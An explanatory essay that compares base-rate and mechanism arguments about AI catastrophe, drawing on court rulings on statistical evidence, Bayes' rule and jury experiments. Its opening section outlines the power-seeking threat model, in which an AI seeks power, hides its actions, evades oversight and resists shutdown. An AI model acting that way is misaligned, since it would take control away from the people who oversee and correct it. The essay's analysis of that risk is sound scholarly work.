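# Base rates versus mechanism evidence in arguments about AI catastrophe

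## Base rates, mechanisms and standards of proof

An AI catastrophe occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. None has happened, and estimates of its likelihood range widely. In September 2026, when the subject reached a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher from within the field. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has given a figure of 10% to 20%. He has also said that anyone who estimates such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

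People making a prediction usually start from either a base rate or mechanism evidence. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases, before accounting for the details of the present one. Mechanism evidence is evidence about the steps that would produce the outcome, whether from theory, experiment or observation. Courts face a related choice, and they often refuse to base a verdict on a statistic alone, even when the statistic makes the verdict probably correct. Scholars have argued about the reasons for more than fifty years.

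### The Blue Bus

In the most debated example, a bus does harm on a city street. There are no witnesses, but 90% of the buses in the area that day belonged to the Blue Bus company. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, thinks a court should not make the company pay, because it would seem unjust to hold it liable merely for its large share of the market.

In a second version of the case, an eyewitness replaces the market figures and testifies that the bus was a Blue Bus. If nobody contradicts the witness, a court would generally find the company liable. But the witness may have hallucinated or lied to smear the company, or another operator's bus may have carried a Blue Bus logo. Smith doubts that anyone asked for the probability that the testimony is true would go as high as 90%. So the court accepts the testimony even though it carries a greater risk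 of error than the market figures, which it rejects.

The figures vary from one telling to the next. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), gave the defendant four-fifths of the blue buses in town, in a hypothetical that he took from a real Massachusetts lawsuit; Lewis Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, makes it 75%. Not everybody shares Smith's reaction, either. Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, put the case to the audience of a legal conference, with the share at 80%. Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, asked them to ignore any inference from either side's failure to bring more evidence. About two thirds of those who answered thought the figure enough to prove the claim. (Leggatt himself did not.)

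The market share is bare statistical evidence because it gives only the share of a class with some feature. The testimony is individualized evidence because it concerns this particular bus. The distinction is less firm than it looks, because a court that believes an eyewitness relies on how often people in such conditions see correctly, which is also a fact about a class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) notes that several scholars contest the distinction on roughly this ground.

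### Two arguments about AI

The track-record argument is that AI probably will not end humanity, because people have made many inventions and none has done so. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. *Morbid thinking*, a post on the blog Bet On It, similarly advises anyone estimating the probability of nightmare scenarios, including hostile AI, to remember first that disasters are rare.

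The power-seeking argument relies on a causal mechanism rather than base rates. Training can produce a capable system with goals that its developers did not intend. Money, computing power and influence would help with almost any goal, and a system cannot achieve its goals while it is switched off. Such a system would therefore have reason to gain power and to stop people from taking that power back. Researchers call the middle step instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means.

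Evidence about what AI systems can do and tend to do bears on the power-seeking argument, which includes no count of past cases. Axios lists abilities that would have to improve a great deal before people could lose control: long-term autonomous planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing such a loss. This evidence can change within a year as the systems change, whereas one more harmless invention hardly alters the track record.

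A base rate is calculated from a reference class, the set of cases being counted. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an insurer, which may count accidents among drivers in the same city and then narrow the class by age or type of car. In the track-record argument, the class is inventions. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* presents a version with a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture in order to rebut it, arguing that somebody could pick another class and get the opposite answer. This is known as the reference class problem.

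Forecasters call predicting from the record of similar cases the outside view, and predicting from the details of the case itself the inside view. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, quotes a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who held that when people apply both methods with equal skill "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Freitas-Groff also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, whose best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Forecasters who follow this approach can still give mechanism evidence considerable weight when they adjust. The advice also comes from questions on which forecasters could later find out whether they had been right.

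Each view can also be used to check the other. Freitas-Groff observes that if instrumental convergence is true of intelligent agents in general, it has implications for intelligent beings other than AI, so their record is a test of it.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a court may find a claim established. In a civil case, the claimant must ordinarily prove disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An allegation can therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and a victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the killing.

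Lawyers increasingly read the civil standard as a number. Lord Simon restated it in 1974 as odds of at least 51 to 49, and Leggatt finds that English judges now commonly write of a probability above 50%. Legal probabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a minority view among legal scholars, holds that every standard of proof is a probability threshold. The usual thresholds are .5 for the balance of probabilities and about .95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt, though some writers prefer .9 for the latter. American courts also have an intermediate standard for serious civil matters, "clear and convincing evidence", which might be .75 or .8. Leggatt accepts that the civil standard means "more probable than not", but he thinks a court can rarely justify any particular number for the strength of its evidence.

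One derivation of the thresholds starts from the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability of guilt on the evidence. A conviction is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, and an acquittal is a mistake with probability p. A court that wants to keep the expected cost of its mistakes as low as possible should convict only if

p / (1 − p) > (cost of convicting an innocent person) / (cost of acquitting a guilty one).

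If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt, p, has to exceed .9 to justify a conviction. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, ten to one gives a threshold of about .91. In a dispute over money, a wrong verdict for the claimant does about as much harm as a wrong verdict for the defendant, so the ratio is about one and the threshold about .5.

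On this reading, the Blue Bus company should easily lose its case, because 90% is far above the civil threshold and close to the criminal one.

### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

Often a court has both a statistic and a witness. Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that governs how to combine them, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 90% is odds of nine to one. The rule is

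posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before considering new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) applies the rule to a hit-and-run accident involving a cab at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue. When the court tests the witness under the same conditions, the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

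The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The witness would report a Blue cab with probability .8 if the cab was Blue and .2 if it was Green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 60 to 85, or 12 to 17, which is a probability of 12/29, about 41%. Counting cabs gives the same result. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Blue ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Green ones for Blue, so 12 of the 29 reports of a Blue cab would be correct.

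Most people answer 80%, the reliability of the witness, and ignore the numbers of cabs. Yet they can use those numbers when there is no witness. When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%. Medical training doesn't do much to prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study that asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half said that someone with a positive result has a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2%, which 11 of the 60 gave.

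People gave the base rate more weight when it suggested a cause. In another version of the cab problem, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but the typical answer fell to 60% because people inferred that Green's drivers were reckless or incompetent. Tversky and Kahneman call a base rate causal if it suggests a factor that makes an outcome more likely in each case, and incidental if it does not. A causal base rate therefore provides a little evidence about mechanism. The track-record argument would also benefit from a causal explanation, because someone who could explain why earlier inventions did not end humanity could then ask whether that explanation applies to AI.

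Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of argument about AI, using the track record to set the prior odds and the evidence about mechanisms to set the likelihood ratio. Freitas-Groff recommends roughly this method, starting with reference classes and then adjusting by the odds ratio that the other arguments imply. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a probability of one in a thousand and finds evidence that is twenty times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The result is about 2%, as it was for the patient. Both inputs are open to dispute, and it is hard to say how to measure the likelihood ratio.

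The rule does exclude a prior of exactly zero, which stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. A person who took *Red teaming existential risk from AI* literally and started from zero could therefore never learn of a danger from any evidence. A record with no extinctions can support a low prior, but not a prior of zero.

Bayes' rule combines base rates with evidence about the particular case, so anyone who accepts it should want both. People still disagree about how much either can justify alone. They dispute whether the absence of past catastrophes is enough reason to dismiss a danger without examining how AI works, and whether an explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe is enough reason to act without any past examples.

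### The proof paradox

Bayes' rule doesn't help in the Blue Bus case, where the statistic is the only evidence. A stronger statistic doesn't seem to help either. Suppose looters hit an electronics store during a riot, and 100 people walk out with televisions. The till recorded only one sale, and the cashier issued no receipt. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of the televisions, and learn nothing else about him. The probability that he stole it is 99%, but exactly the same evidence would count against the one customer who paid. Smith holds that it would be a serious wrong to prosecute, convict or punish Joe.

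Suppose instead that a thief took just one television, a witness names Joe, and the police find the television in his possession. A court might well convict him, even though the probability that he is guilty may be below 99%, because the witness could be lying and somebody could have planted the television.

This is the proof paradox. Standards of proof appear to be probability thresholds, and bare statistics can pass any threshold short of certainty, yet they seem unfit to support a verdict. A legal probabilist can reply that the preference for witnesses is a prejudice, citing the many psychological findings on how unreliable witnesses are, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few have done so. Another reply is that a claimant who offers only a market share has a suspiciously thin case, so the court should lower its estimate of the probability that the claim is true.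 That may resolve the Blue Bus case, but it helps much less with the looted store, where nobody is to blame for the lack of evidence. Many philosophers conclude that a verdict needs something besides high probability, but they disagree about what.

Ross says courts could accept bare statistics always, never or only sometimes. He thinks always accepting them is implausible, since that would let in statistics about race or sex. The choice between never and sometimes matters in practice because a DNA match from a database search can be the only evidence against a defendant, and the forensic scientist supplies a statistical estimate.

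Smith finds the same puzzle outside the courtroom. It is also unjust to tell Joe's employer that Joe is a thief purely because looters took 99 of the 100 televisions. Smith allows that it is reasonable to believe Joe very probably stole the television, but concluding that he did steal it is a further step. People can stop before that step, but a court can't because, as Ross points out, it has no verdict of "probably guilty".

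### A future event and a policy

Whether Joe stole the television is a question of past fact, while the AI case involves choosing a policy about a possible future catastrophe.

English courts treat the future differently from the past. Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B (Children)* (2008) that the law assigns a disputed past fact a value of 0 or 1 and uses the burden of proof to settle any doubt. Lord Diplock had drawn the contrast in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), a case about damages for future losses. A court deciding what did happen treats anything "more probable than not" as certain, but a court considering what will happen estimates the chances and adjusts the damages to match. Leggatt's example is a divorce court that reduces a financial award for the chance that a former spouse will remarry. A policymaker thinking about AI is closer to the divorce court than to Joe's jury, because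 nobody has to declare a catastrophe proved or not proved, and a government can choose among measures of very different severity.

Leggatt also gives an arithmetical reason not to treat the probable as certain, taken from a judgment by Mr Justice Mostyn. Suppose a baby's oxygen supply failed, and there is a 55% probability that somebody turned off a tap. If somebody did, there is a 60% probability that it was a student nurse, by accident. A court that treats it as settled that somebody turned off the tap will find that the nurse did it, although the probability of that is 60% of 55%, or 33%. The power-seeking argument also has several steps, since training has to produce unintended goals and the system has to be capable enough, seek power and succeed. A policymaker who found each step somewhat more likely than not, and rounded each one up to a certainty, could reach a conclusion that is probably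 false in the same way.

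## How courts have ruled on statistical evidence

A judge can keep a statistic from deciding a case by ruling it inadmissible, so the jury never hears it, or by admitting it but holding it insufficient, meaning that no reasonable jury could reach a verdict on it alone. The proof paradox concerns insufficiency, but many of the rulings people cite when discussing it concern admissibility, and judges exclude statistics for ordinary reasons, for example because the numbers were invented.

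### A majority of chances

In *Day v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1902), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine set aside a $4,000 jury verdict against the railroad. A train had killed Edwin Day in July 1899 when he drove a cart onto a crossing in North Berwick, and Lottie Day had sued over his death. Maine law required the plaintiff in such a case to prove that the victim had been careful, and nobody had testified that Day looked or listened for a train.

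The plaintiff argued that Day had good reason not to. A minute or two earlier, railroad workers had moved a hand-car over the crossing towards the oncoming train. They had to go nearly 1,000 feet to reach a place where a train could pass them, so anyone who saw them set off could assume that no train would come for a while. But nobody knew whether Day had seen them. He was about 500 feet away at the time, driving parallel to the track.

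Justice Emery granted that Day had probably seen them, but thought this made no difference because he considered a greater chance neither proof nor even evidence. He compared it to a throw of dice. Sixes are unlikely, but he argued that nobody can tell from this how a given throw came out, and that the slightest real evidence of sixes would outweigh all the probability against them. Under Bayes' rule, slight evidence would not be enough. With two dice, the odds against a double six are 35 to 1, so a report of a double six makes it more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio is above 35.

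Emery confined his rule to litigation. People may rely on mere probability in their own affairs, he wrote, but someone who wants a court's judgment "must adduce evidence other than a majority of chances". This limit matters to anyone who wants to apply the rule to public policy. Also, nobody had measured the chances in Day's case; the judges were guessing what a man on a hay cart would notice.

At a second trial, a new witness said he had seen Day stop for two or three seconds, look up the track, and then whip the horse into a trot. In its second ruling, *Day v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1903), the court found it almost certain that Day had noticed the train and tried to cross ahead of it. The railroad won again, this time with evidence about what Day did.

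In another early case, the court was less opposed to using frequencies as evidence. In *Clare v. New York & New England Railroad*, a Massachusetts case of 1896, a man had fallen, and the railroad was responsible only if a slipping gear had caused the fall. He might also have caught his clothes on a crank, lost his balance or had an attack of vertigo. The court would not let a jury choose among these causes, because jurors could not have learned from common experience how often each one occurs. A jury that knew this might have been allowed to choose.

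### The lawsuit behind the Blue Bus

The real bus case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), had more evidence than the hypothetical does. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, towards Winthrop Highlands when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour run by way of Main Street, so one of its buses should have been coming towards her at about that time. The trial judge nevertheless directed a verdict for the company, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed.

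Justice Spalding wrote that private and chartered buses could also use Main Street, so the ownership of this one was "a matter of conjecture". He ruled that it was not enough that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim. He took two examples from a 1940 Massachusetts ruling. Even if coloured cars outnumber black ones among the current year's models, a court may not find on that basis that an undescribed car was coloured. A court also may not find that a particular man did not die of cancer just because only a minority of men do.

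Spalding required the people deciding a claim to have "actual belief" in it, derived from the evidence. Under that test, a juror could think a claim 80% likely and still have to reject it. That leaves the question of why a high probability should not produce belief.

Nobody gave the court a percentage. Scholars added the 80% and 90% figures later, when they turned the case into a hypothetical. A judge who thinks that the chances "somewhat favor" a claim has not had to decide what to do with figures that high. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a weak statistical case will fail, but weaker evidence of what a court would do with a well-supported figure of 90%.

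### *People v. Collins*

In June 1964 somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour watering his lawn saw a white woman with a dark blonde ponytail run out of the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, but Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour had been unsure of Malcolm at a line-up.

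To strengthen the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who explained the product rule. If several events are independent of one another, the probability that all of them occur is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities: 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The result was

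1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000.

The prosecutor wanted the jury to infer a one in 12 million chance that the Collinses were innocent. He added that this estimate was conservative and that the true figure was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both, and Malcolm appealed. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction by six votes to one.

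The instructor had said that he could not estimate how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor made up all six probabilities and invited the jurors to substitute their own. Nobody had shown that the six features were independent either, and most bearded men also have moustaches. If all of them did, the 1 in 4 for moustaches would drop out and the product would be 1 in 3 million, before any correction for other overlaps. The correct method is to use the share of bearded men who have moustaches, and to estimate each later feature among people who have all the earlier ones. Similarly, anyone who multiplies probabilities for the steps of the power-seeking argument has to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

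The prosecutor would have misinterpreted the figure of 1 in 12 million even if it had been well founded. It was the probability that a couple picked at random would fit the description, but the prosecutor treated it as the probability that a couple who did fit was innocent, a mistake now known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

The court worked through the difference in an appendix. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been at the scene, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the description. The probability is about .37 that no couple fits, .37 that exactly one fits, and .26 that two or more fit. The witnesses saw a couple who fit, so there was at least one. The probability that at least one other couple also fit is therefore .26 / (.37 + .26), or a little over 40%.

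That is still not the probability that the Collinses were innocent. If nothing else had set them apart from the other couples, the prior odds of guilt would have been one to 12 million. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 12 million gives even odds of guilt. But there was other evidence against them. When the police came, Malcolm ran out of the back door and hid in a neighbour's closet. The couple also gave different accounts of where they had got $35 to pay traffic fines on the day after the robbery. Given this evidence, a jury could have started from much higher odds of guilt than one to 12 million, but the prosecutor's calculation left it out.

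Parts of the opinion object to more than these errors. Justice Sullivan wrote that no equation could establish that the witnesses had described the couple correctly, and that few jurors could resist giving too much weight to a number presented as a measure of guilt. He called the whole enterprise gravely misguided. Yet he found "no inherent incompatibility between the disciplines of law and mathematics". The case is weak authority for a general ban on statistics, because a calculation with invented inputs, overlapping factors and a misread result would be worthless in any setting.

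Crump (2024), in *The New People v. Collins*, argues that the court's reasoning was wrong by today's standards, even if the result is defensible. He criticizes the court for faulting the mathematics because it didn't prove guilt by itself, which no single piece of evidence has to do. The court has also accepted the product rule when the inputs were better. *People v. Soto* (1999) let prosecutors use it to calculate the statistics that accompany a DNA match, because population geneticists generally accept it for that purpose.

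### A logo on a truck

*Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1979) arose from a 1974 accident in Michigan, in which ice from the top of a yellow truck smashed a passing car's windshield and Joyce Kaminsky lost an eye. Witnesses could identify the truck only by its colour and its Hertz logo. Both sides agreed that Hertz owned about 90% of the vehicles with that logo, and that the rest belonged to licensees, franchisees, or buyers who had left the logo on. The trial judge ended the case in Hertz's favour, reasoning that a verdict against it would be guesswork, but the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling.

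The appeal court held that the logo and colours raised a presumption that Hertz owned or controlled the truck. Hertz could rebut the presumption with evidence, a jury would decide whether it had done so, and the ultimate burden of proof would stay with the Kaminskys. The court did not find Hertz liable, although some writers cite the case as one won on a bare statistic.

The judges had reasons besides the 90%. They thought a company that advertises on its trucks should answer for them, and that Hertz could check business records the Kaminskys did not have. A couple who followed the truck for about two miles had seen no other name on it, and Michigan law required heavy vehicles to display the owner's name.

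Martin Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical. Eyewitness testimony doesn't become a bare statistic when research puts a percentage on its reliability, and he thinks the same is true of a logo. The Blue Bus company's 90% is only its market share, whereas in *Kaminsky* people read a name on the truck that did the damage, and the 90% measures how reliably that name identifies the truck's owner.

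### Paying by market share

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic oestrogen that drug companies sold between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Sindell later had a malignant tumour removed and alleged that exposure to the drug before birth had caused it. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and after so many years nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken, so under the ordinary rules she had no case against any of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let her sue.

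The majority adapted a 1948 ruling about two hunters who had both fired carelessly in the plaintiff's direction. Each hunter was liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. Only five of the 200 drug companies were before the court in Sindell's appeal, and quite possibly none of them had made the pills, so applying the same rule to them would have been unfair. The majority instead required Sindell to sue companies that together had sold a "substantial" share of the DES. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

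Suppose DES injured 1,000 women equally, and one company had 20% of the market and another had 60%. If courts held a company liable only when its share exceeded 50%, the first would pay nothing, though its pills had injured about 200 of the women, and the second would pay for all 1,000. Under market-share liability, the first would pay the equivalent of 200 injuries and the second the equivalent of 600. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay when it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. That is true of any single case, but the majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own product had done.

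The court relaxed its demands, but it scaled the payment to the probability, as courts do with future losses. It never used a market share to find that a particular company had made the pills. The defendants also deserved little sympathy if the allegations were true, since all of them had sold the same dangerous drug without adequate testing, whereas the Blue Bus company had done nothing wrong unless the bus was its own.

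### Relative risk above 2

Courts come closest to accepting statistics alone in cases about toxic substances. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that the plaintiff must prove both general causation, that the substance can cause the injury, and specific causation, that it caused the plaintiff's injury. The scientific evidence comes from studies of groups. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, says that epidemiology addresses general rather than specific causation. Lawyers use a short calculation to get from general to specific causation.

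The relative risk, RR, is the rate of a disease among people exposed to a substance divided by the rate among people who were not. Let r be the rate without exposure. The rate with exposure is then RR × r. Of those cases, r would have occurred anyway, and the exposure accounts for the rest. Its share of the cases among exposed people is

(RR × r − r) / (RR × r) = (RR − 1) / RR.

At a relative risk of 1.5, the substance accounts for one third of disease cases among exposed patients. At 2 it accounts for exactly half, and at 3 for two thirds. If nothing else distinguishes one exposed patient from another, the substance more likely than not caused a given patient's disease only when the relative risk is above 2.

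The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule in 1995 to claims that the drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Limb defects like those in the case occur in about one birth in a thousand without the drug, so the families had to show a rate of more than two in a thousand among children whose mothers had taken it. None of their experts could do so, and the families lost. The judges added that a relative risk below 2 counts against the claim that the drug caused a particular child's defect, even if it suggests that the drug causes some defects.

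The judges admitted that the rule produces injustice. At a relative risk of 1.9, the drug would be responsible for 47% of the injuries, but nobody could recover damages. At 2.1, everybody could, including the 48% whom the drug had not harmed. The judges allowed a plaintiff with a lower figure to add evidence about herself. For example, a woman who does not drink might show that the risk from smoking is higher among non-drinkers than the general figure suggests.

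Courts differ in how they treat the relative-risk threshold of 2. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists a 2001 New York ruling that required a relative risk greater than 2 and a 2005 federal appeal that discussed the question without deciding it. Judges often use the threshold to keep claims out, as in the Bendectin case. But a court that lets a plaintiff win on a relative risk of 3 accepts a two-thirds probability that the exposure caused her illness, which is lower than the Blue Bus company's 90%, and it does so with no evidence about her beyond her exposure and illness.

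The arithmetic works only if the study measured a real causal effect and the plaintiff resembles the people in it. It also misses injuries that would have happened eventually but that the substance caused to happen sooner. Courts accept these weaknesses because there is often no better evidence. In the Bendectin case, nobody could tell by examining a child what had caused the birth defect.

The 50% threshold for proving causation applies in lawsuits. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's remark that an agency may prohibit a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship".

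### DNA matches and *R v Adams*

Most DNA evidence confirms a suspicion the police already have. In a cold hit, the police match a crime-scene sample to somebody in a database who has no other known connection to the crime. An expert tells the jury how unlikely another person is to have the same profile. Martin Smith cites three American cases between 2005 and 2009, from Tennessee, Ohio and California, in which a conviction rested on a cold hit and little or nothing else. Other cold-hit prosecutions have ended in acquittals or reversals on appeal. Smith reports signs that such convictions will become more common as databases grow. He also leans towards classing DNA matches as statistical evidence, which would make these convictions the clearest exception in criminal law.

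The English case of Denis Adams shows how much can depend on the figure. The prosecution charged him with rape, and its only incriminating evidence was a DNA match. The victim did not pick him out of an identity parade. She had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37, and she thought he looked about 40. His girlfriend gave him an alibi. The prosecution put the chance of a match with somebody else at 1 in 200 million, while the defence thought 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, was more accurate.

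The defence called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, to teach the jury Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 million men could have committed the crime, making the prior odds that Adams was guilty about one to 20 million. The prosecution's figure raises those odds to ten to one, a 91% probability of guilt. The lowest defence figure raises them only to one to ten, or about 9%. A juror then has to lower either probability to account for the failed identification and the alibi.

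After a jury convicted Adams, the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in *R v Adams* (1996) because the trial judge had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use Bayes' rule. The court also disapproved of presenting the rule to juries at all, because it thought jurors should weigh evidence by common sense and not by formula. The experts at the retrial nevertheless agreed on a questionnaire with boxes for the jurors' own probabilities. In one box, jurors could enter how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker. The second jury also convicted Adams, and the Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal and repeated its criticism of the method.

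The court's advice to trial judges still involves much the same arithmetic. The judge should turn the match probability into the number of people expected to have the profile. At 1 in 20 million, in a country of 60 million, two or three other people will probably have it, and the jury must use the rest of the evidence to decide whether the defendant is the guilty one. A juror who follows that advice can hardly convict on the match alone. At 1 in 200 million, the expected number of other people falls to 0.3, and the match is much stronger evidence. Even that figure did not allow for close relatives, and Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested.

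The court left the statistic in evidence but rejected a way of reasoning about it. Adams's conviction stood, although everything else the jury heard pointed towards innocence.

### Reluctance and its exceptions

Martin Smith thinks courts are generally reluctant to rest a finding of guilt or liability on statistics. Besides *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, he lists nine cases that writers have cited as examples of courts refusing to do so, from a 1908 railway case to a 2000 English criminal appeal. One is *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), which concerned how much heroin a smuggler had carried. The list supports his view, but scholars collected these cases because they illustrate the puzzle, so it cannot show how often courts reject statistical evidence.

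Some of the best-known refusals are also rulings on admissibility, and judges have given very different reasons for them. In *State v. Sneed* (1966), a New Mexico court rejected odds that rested on estimates nobody had validated. In *State v. Carlson* (1978), a Minnesota court did not dispute the figures but feared that jurors would give them too much weight. In *Stephens v. State* (1989), a Wyoming court thought the statistics irrelevant to guilt. Anyone has reason to reject a number based on bad data, but the worry about jurors applies less to a government that employs its own statisticians.

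The rulings suggest that courts are strongly reluctant to find that somebody did something merely because most members of a class did. They tend to make exceptions where nobody could expect better evidence, as with DES and birth defects, or where the figure is as extreme as a DNA match. The courts in Maine and Massachusetts rejected probabilities that nobody had measured, and the prosecutor in *Collins* made his up. None of those courts had to decide whether a high, well-measured share of a class is enough on its own, which is the question philosophers argue about.

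## Experiments on how people judge statistical evidence

Psychologists have asked mock jurors to decide a version of the Blue Bus case in which there is an 80% probability that the company's bus was responsible. The jurors mostly judge that probability correctly, but many still refuse to find the company liable. This differs from the cab problem, where people misjudge the probability because they ignore the base rate.

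### Mrs. Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells published the first of these experiments in 1992, and *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) describes it in detail. In the case participants judged, Mrs. Prob is walking her dog along a county road when a swerving bus kills the dog. She is colour-blind, so she can't say what colour the bus was. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road, and she sues Blue. Wells told participants to follow the preponderance of the evidence, so anyone who thought Blue was more likely than not to be responsible should have ruled against it.

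Wells varied where the 80% came from. In the tyre-track version, an official compares tracks from the scene with all ten buses of each company and finds that they match eight Blue buses and two Grey ones, so eight of the ten buses that could have killed the dog are Blue. In the tyre-track-belief version, the official uses a matching method that is correct 80% of the time and testifies that, based on the result, he believes a Blue bus killed the dog.

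Tripp's undergraduate thesis, *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (2010), describes another version, with a witness at a weigh station ten minutes' drive from the accident. He wrote "blue bus" in his logbook ten minutes before the accident, and records show that he gets the colour right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, as in the cab problem, but the probability that the bus was blue is 80% only if Blue and Grey buses are equally common on the road.

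In both tyre-track versions, participants put the probability that a Blue bus killed the dog at about 80%. Fewer than 20% ruled against the company in the plain version, but nearly 70% did when the official stated his belief. This gap is called the Wells effect.

Wells thought the result refuted threshold models of jury decisions, in which jurors revise a probability with each piece of evidence and rule against the defendant once it passes a fixed level. His participants all had the same instruction and gave about the same probability, so they should have reached about the same verdicts. One possible reply is that they didn't believe the figure they reported. Tripp points out that they could easily have copied it from the case summary. But anyone who makes that reply has to explain why the same 80% was more believable when it came with an official's opinion.

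### Fact-to-evidence reasoning

Wells's own explanation is that jurors reason from the disputed fact back to the evidence, which he called fact-to-evidence reasoning. They suppose that a Grey bus killed the dog and ask whether they would then have to reject any of the testimony. In the plain tyre-track version they would not, because the tracks would still match eight Blue buses and two Grey ones. In the belief version, they would have to conclude that the official was wrong. Wells held that evidence has little effect on a verdict unless jurors would have to reject some of it if the opposite were true. This condition resembles sensitivity, which some philosophers require for knowledge.

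The track-record argument about AI fails the same test, because the count of past harmless inventions would be accurate whether or not AI turned out to be harmless. If people judge AI the way Wells thinks jurors judge bus cases, they could accept that the record makes a catastrophe improbable and still be reluctant to conclude that none will happen.

The explanation fits Wells's results as a description of jurors. It is harder to defend as advice, because the official's belief rests entirely on a test that is wrong one time in five. A juror who knows how reliable the test is learns nothing more from hearing that the official believes the result.

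### Imagining a Grey bus

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, tested several other explanations, including that jurors prefer a person's judgment to a number and that they want somebody to state a conclusion for them. But according to Tripp's summary, participants accepted a computer program's conclusion about the Blue Bus Company as readily as a human witness's. Verdicts also didn't differ significantly according to whether the witness stated a conclusion.

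The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. In the plain tyre-track version, two Grey buses fully match the tracks, and either could have killed the dog. Niedermeier and his co-authors compared this with a version in which the tracks partially match one bus from each company, and a test gives an 80% probability that the Blue bus did it. Participants again put the probability of Blue's guilt at about 80% in both versions, but they ruled against Blue 25% of the time when the matches were complete and 47% when they were partial. They also found it easier to imagine that a Grey bus was guilty when the matches were complete.

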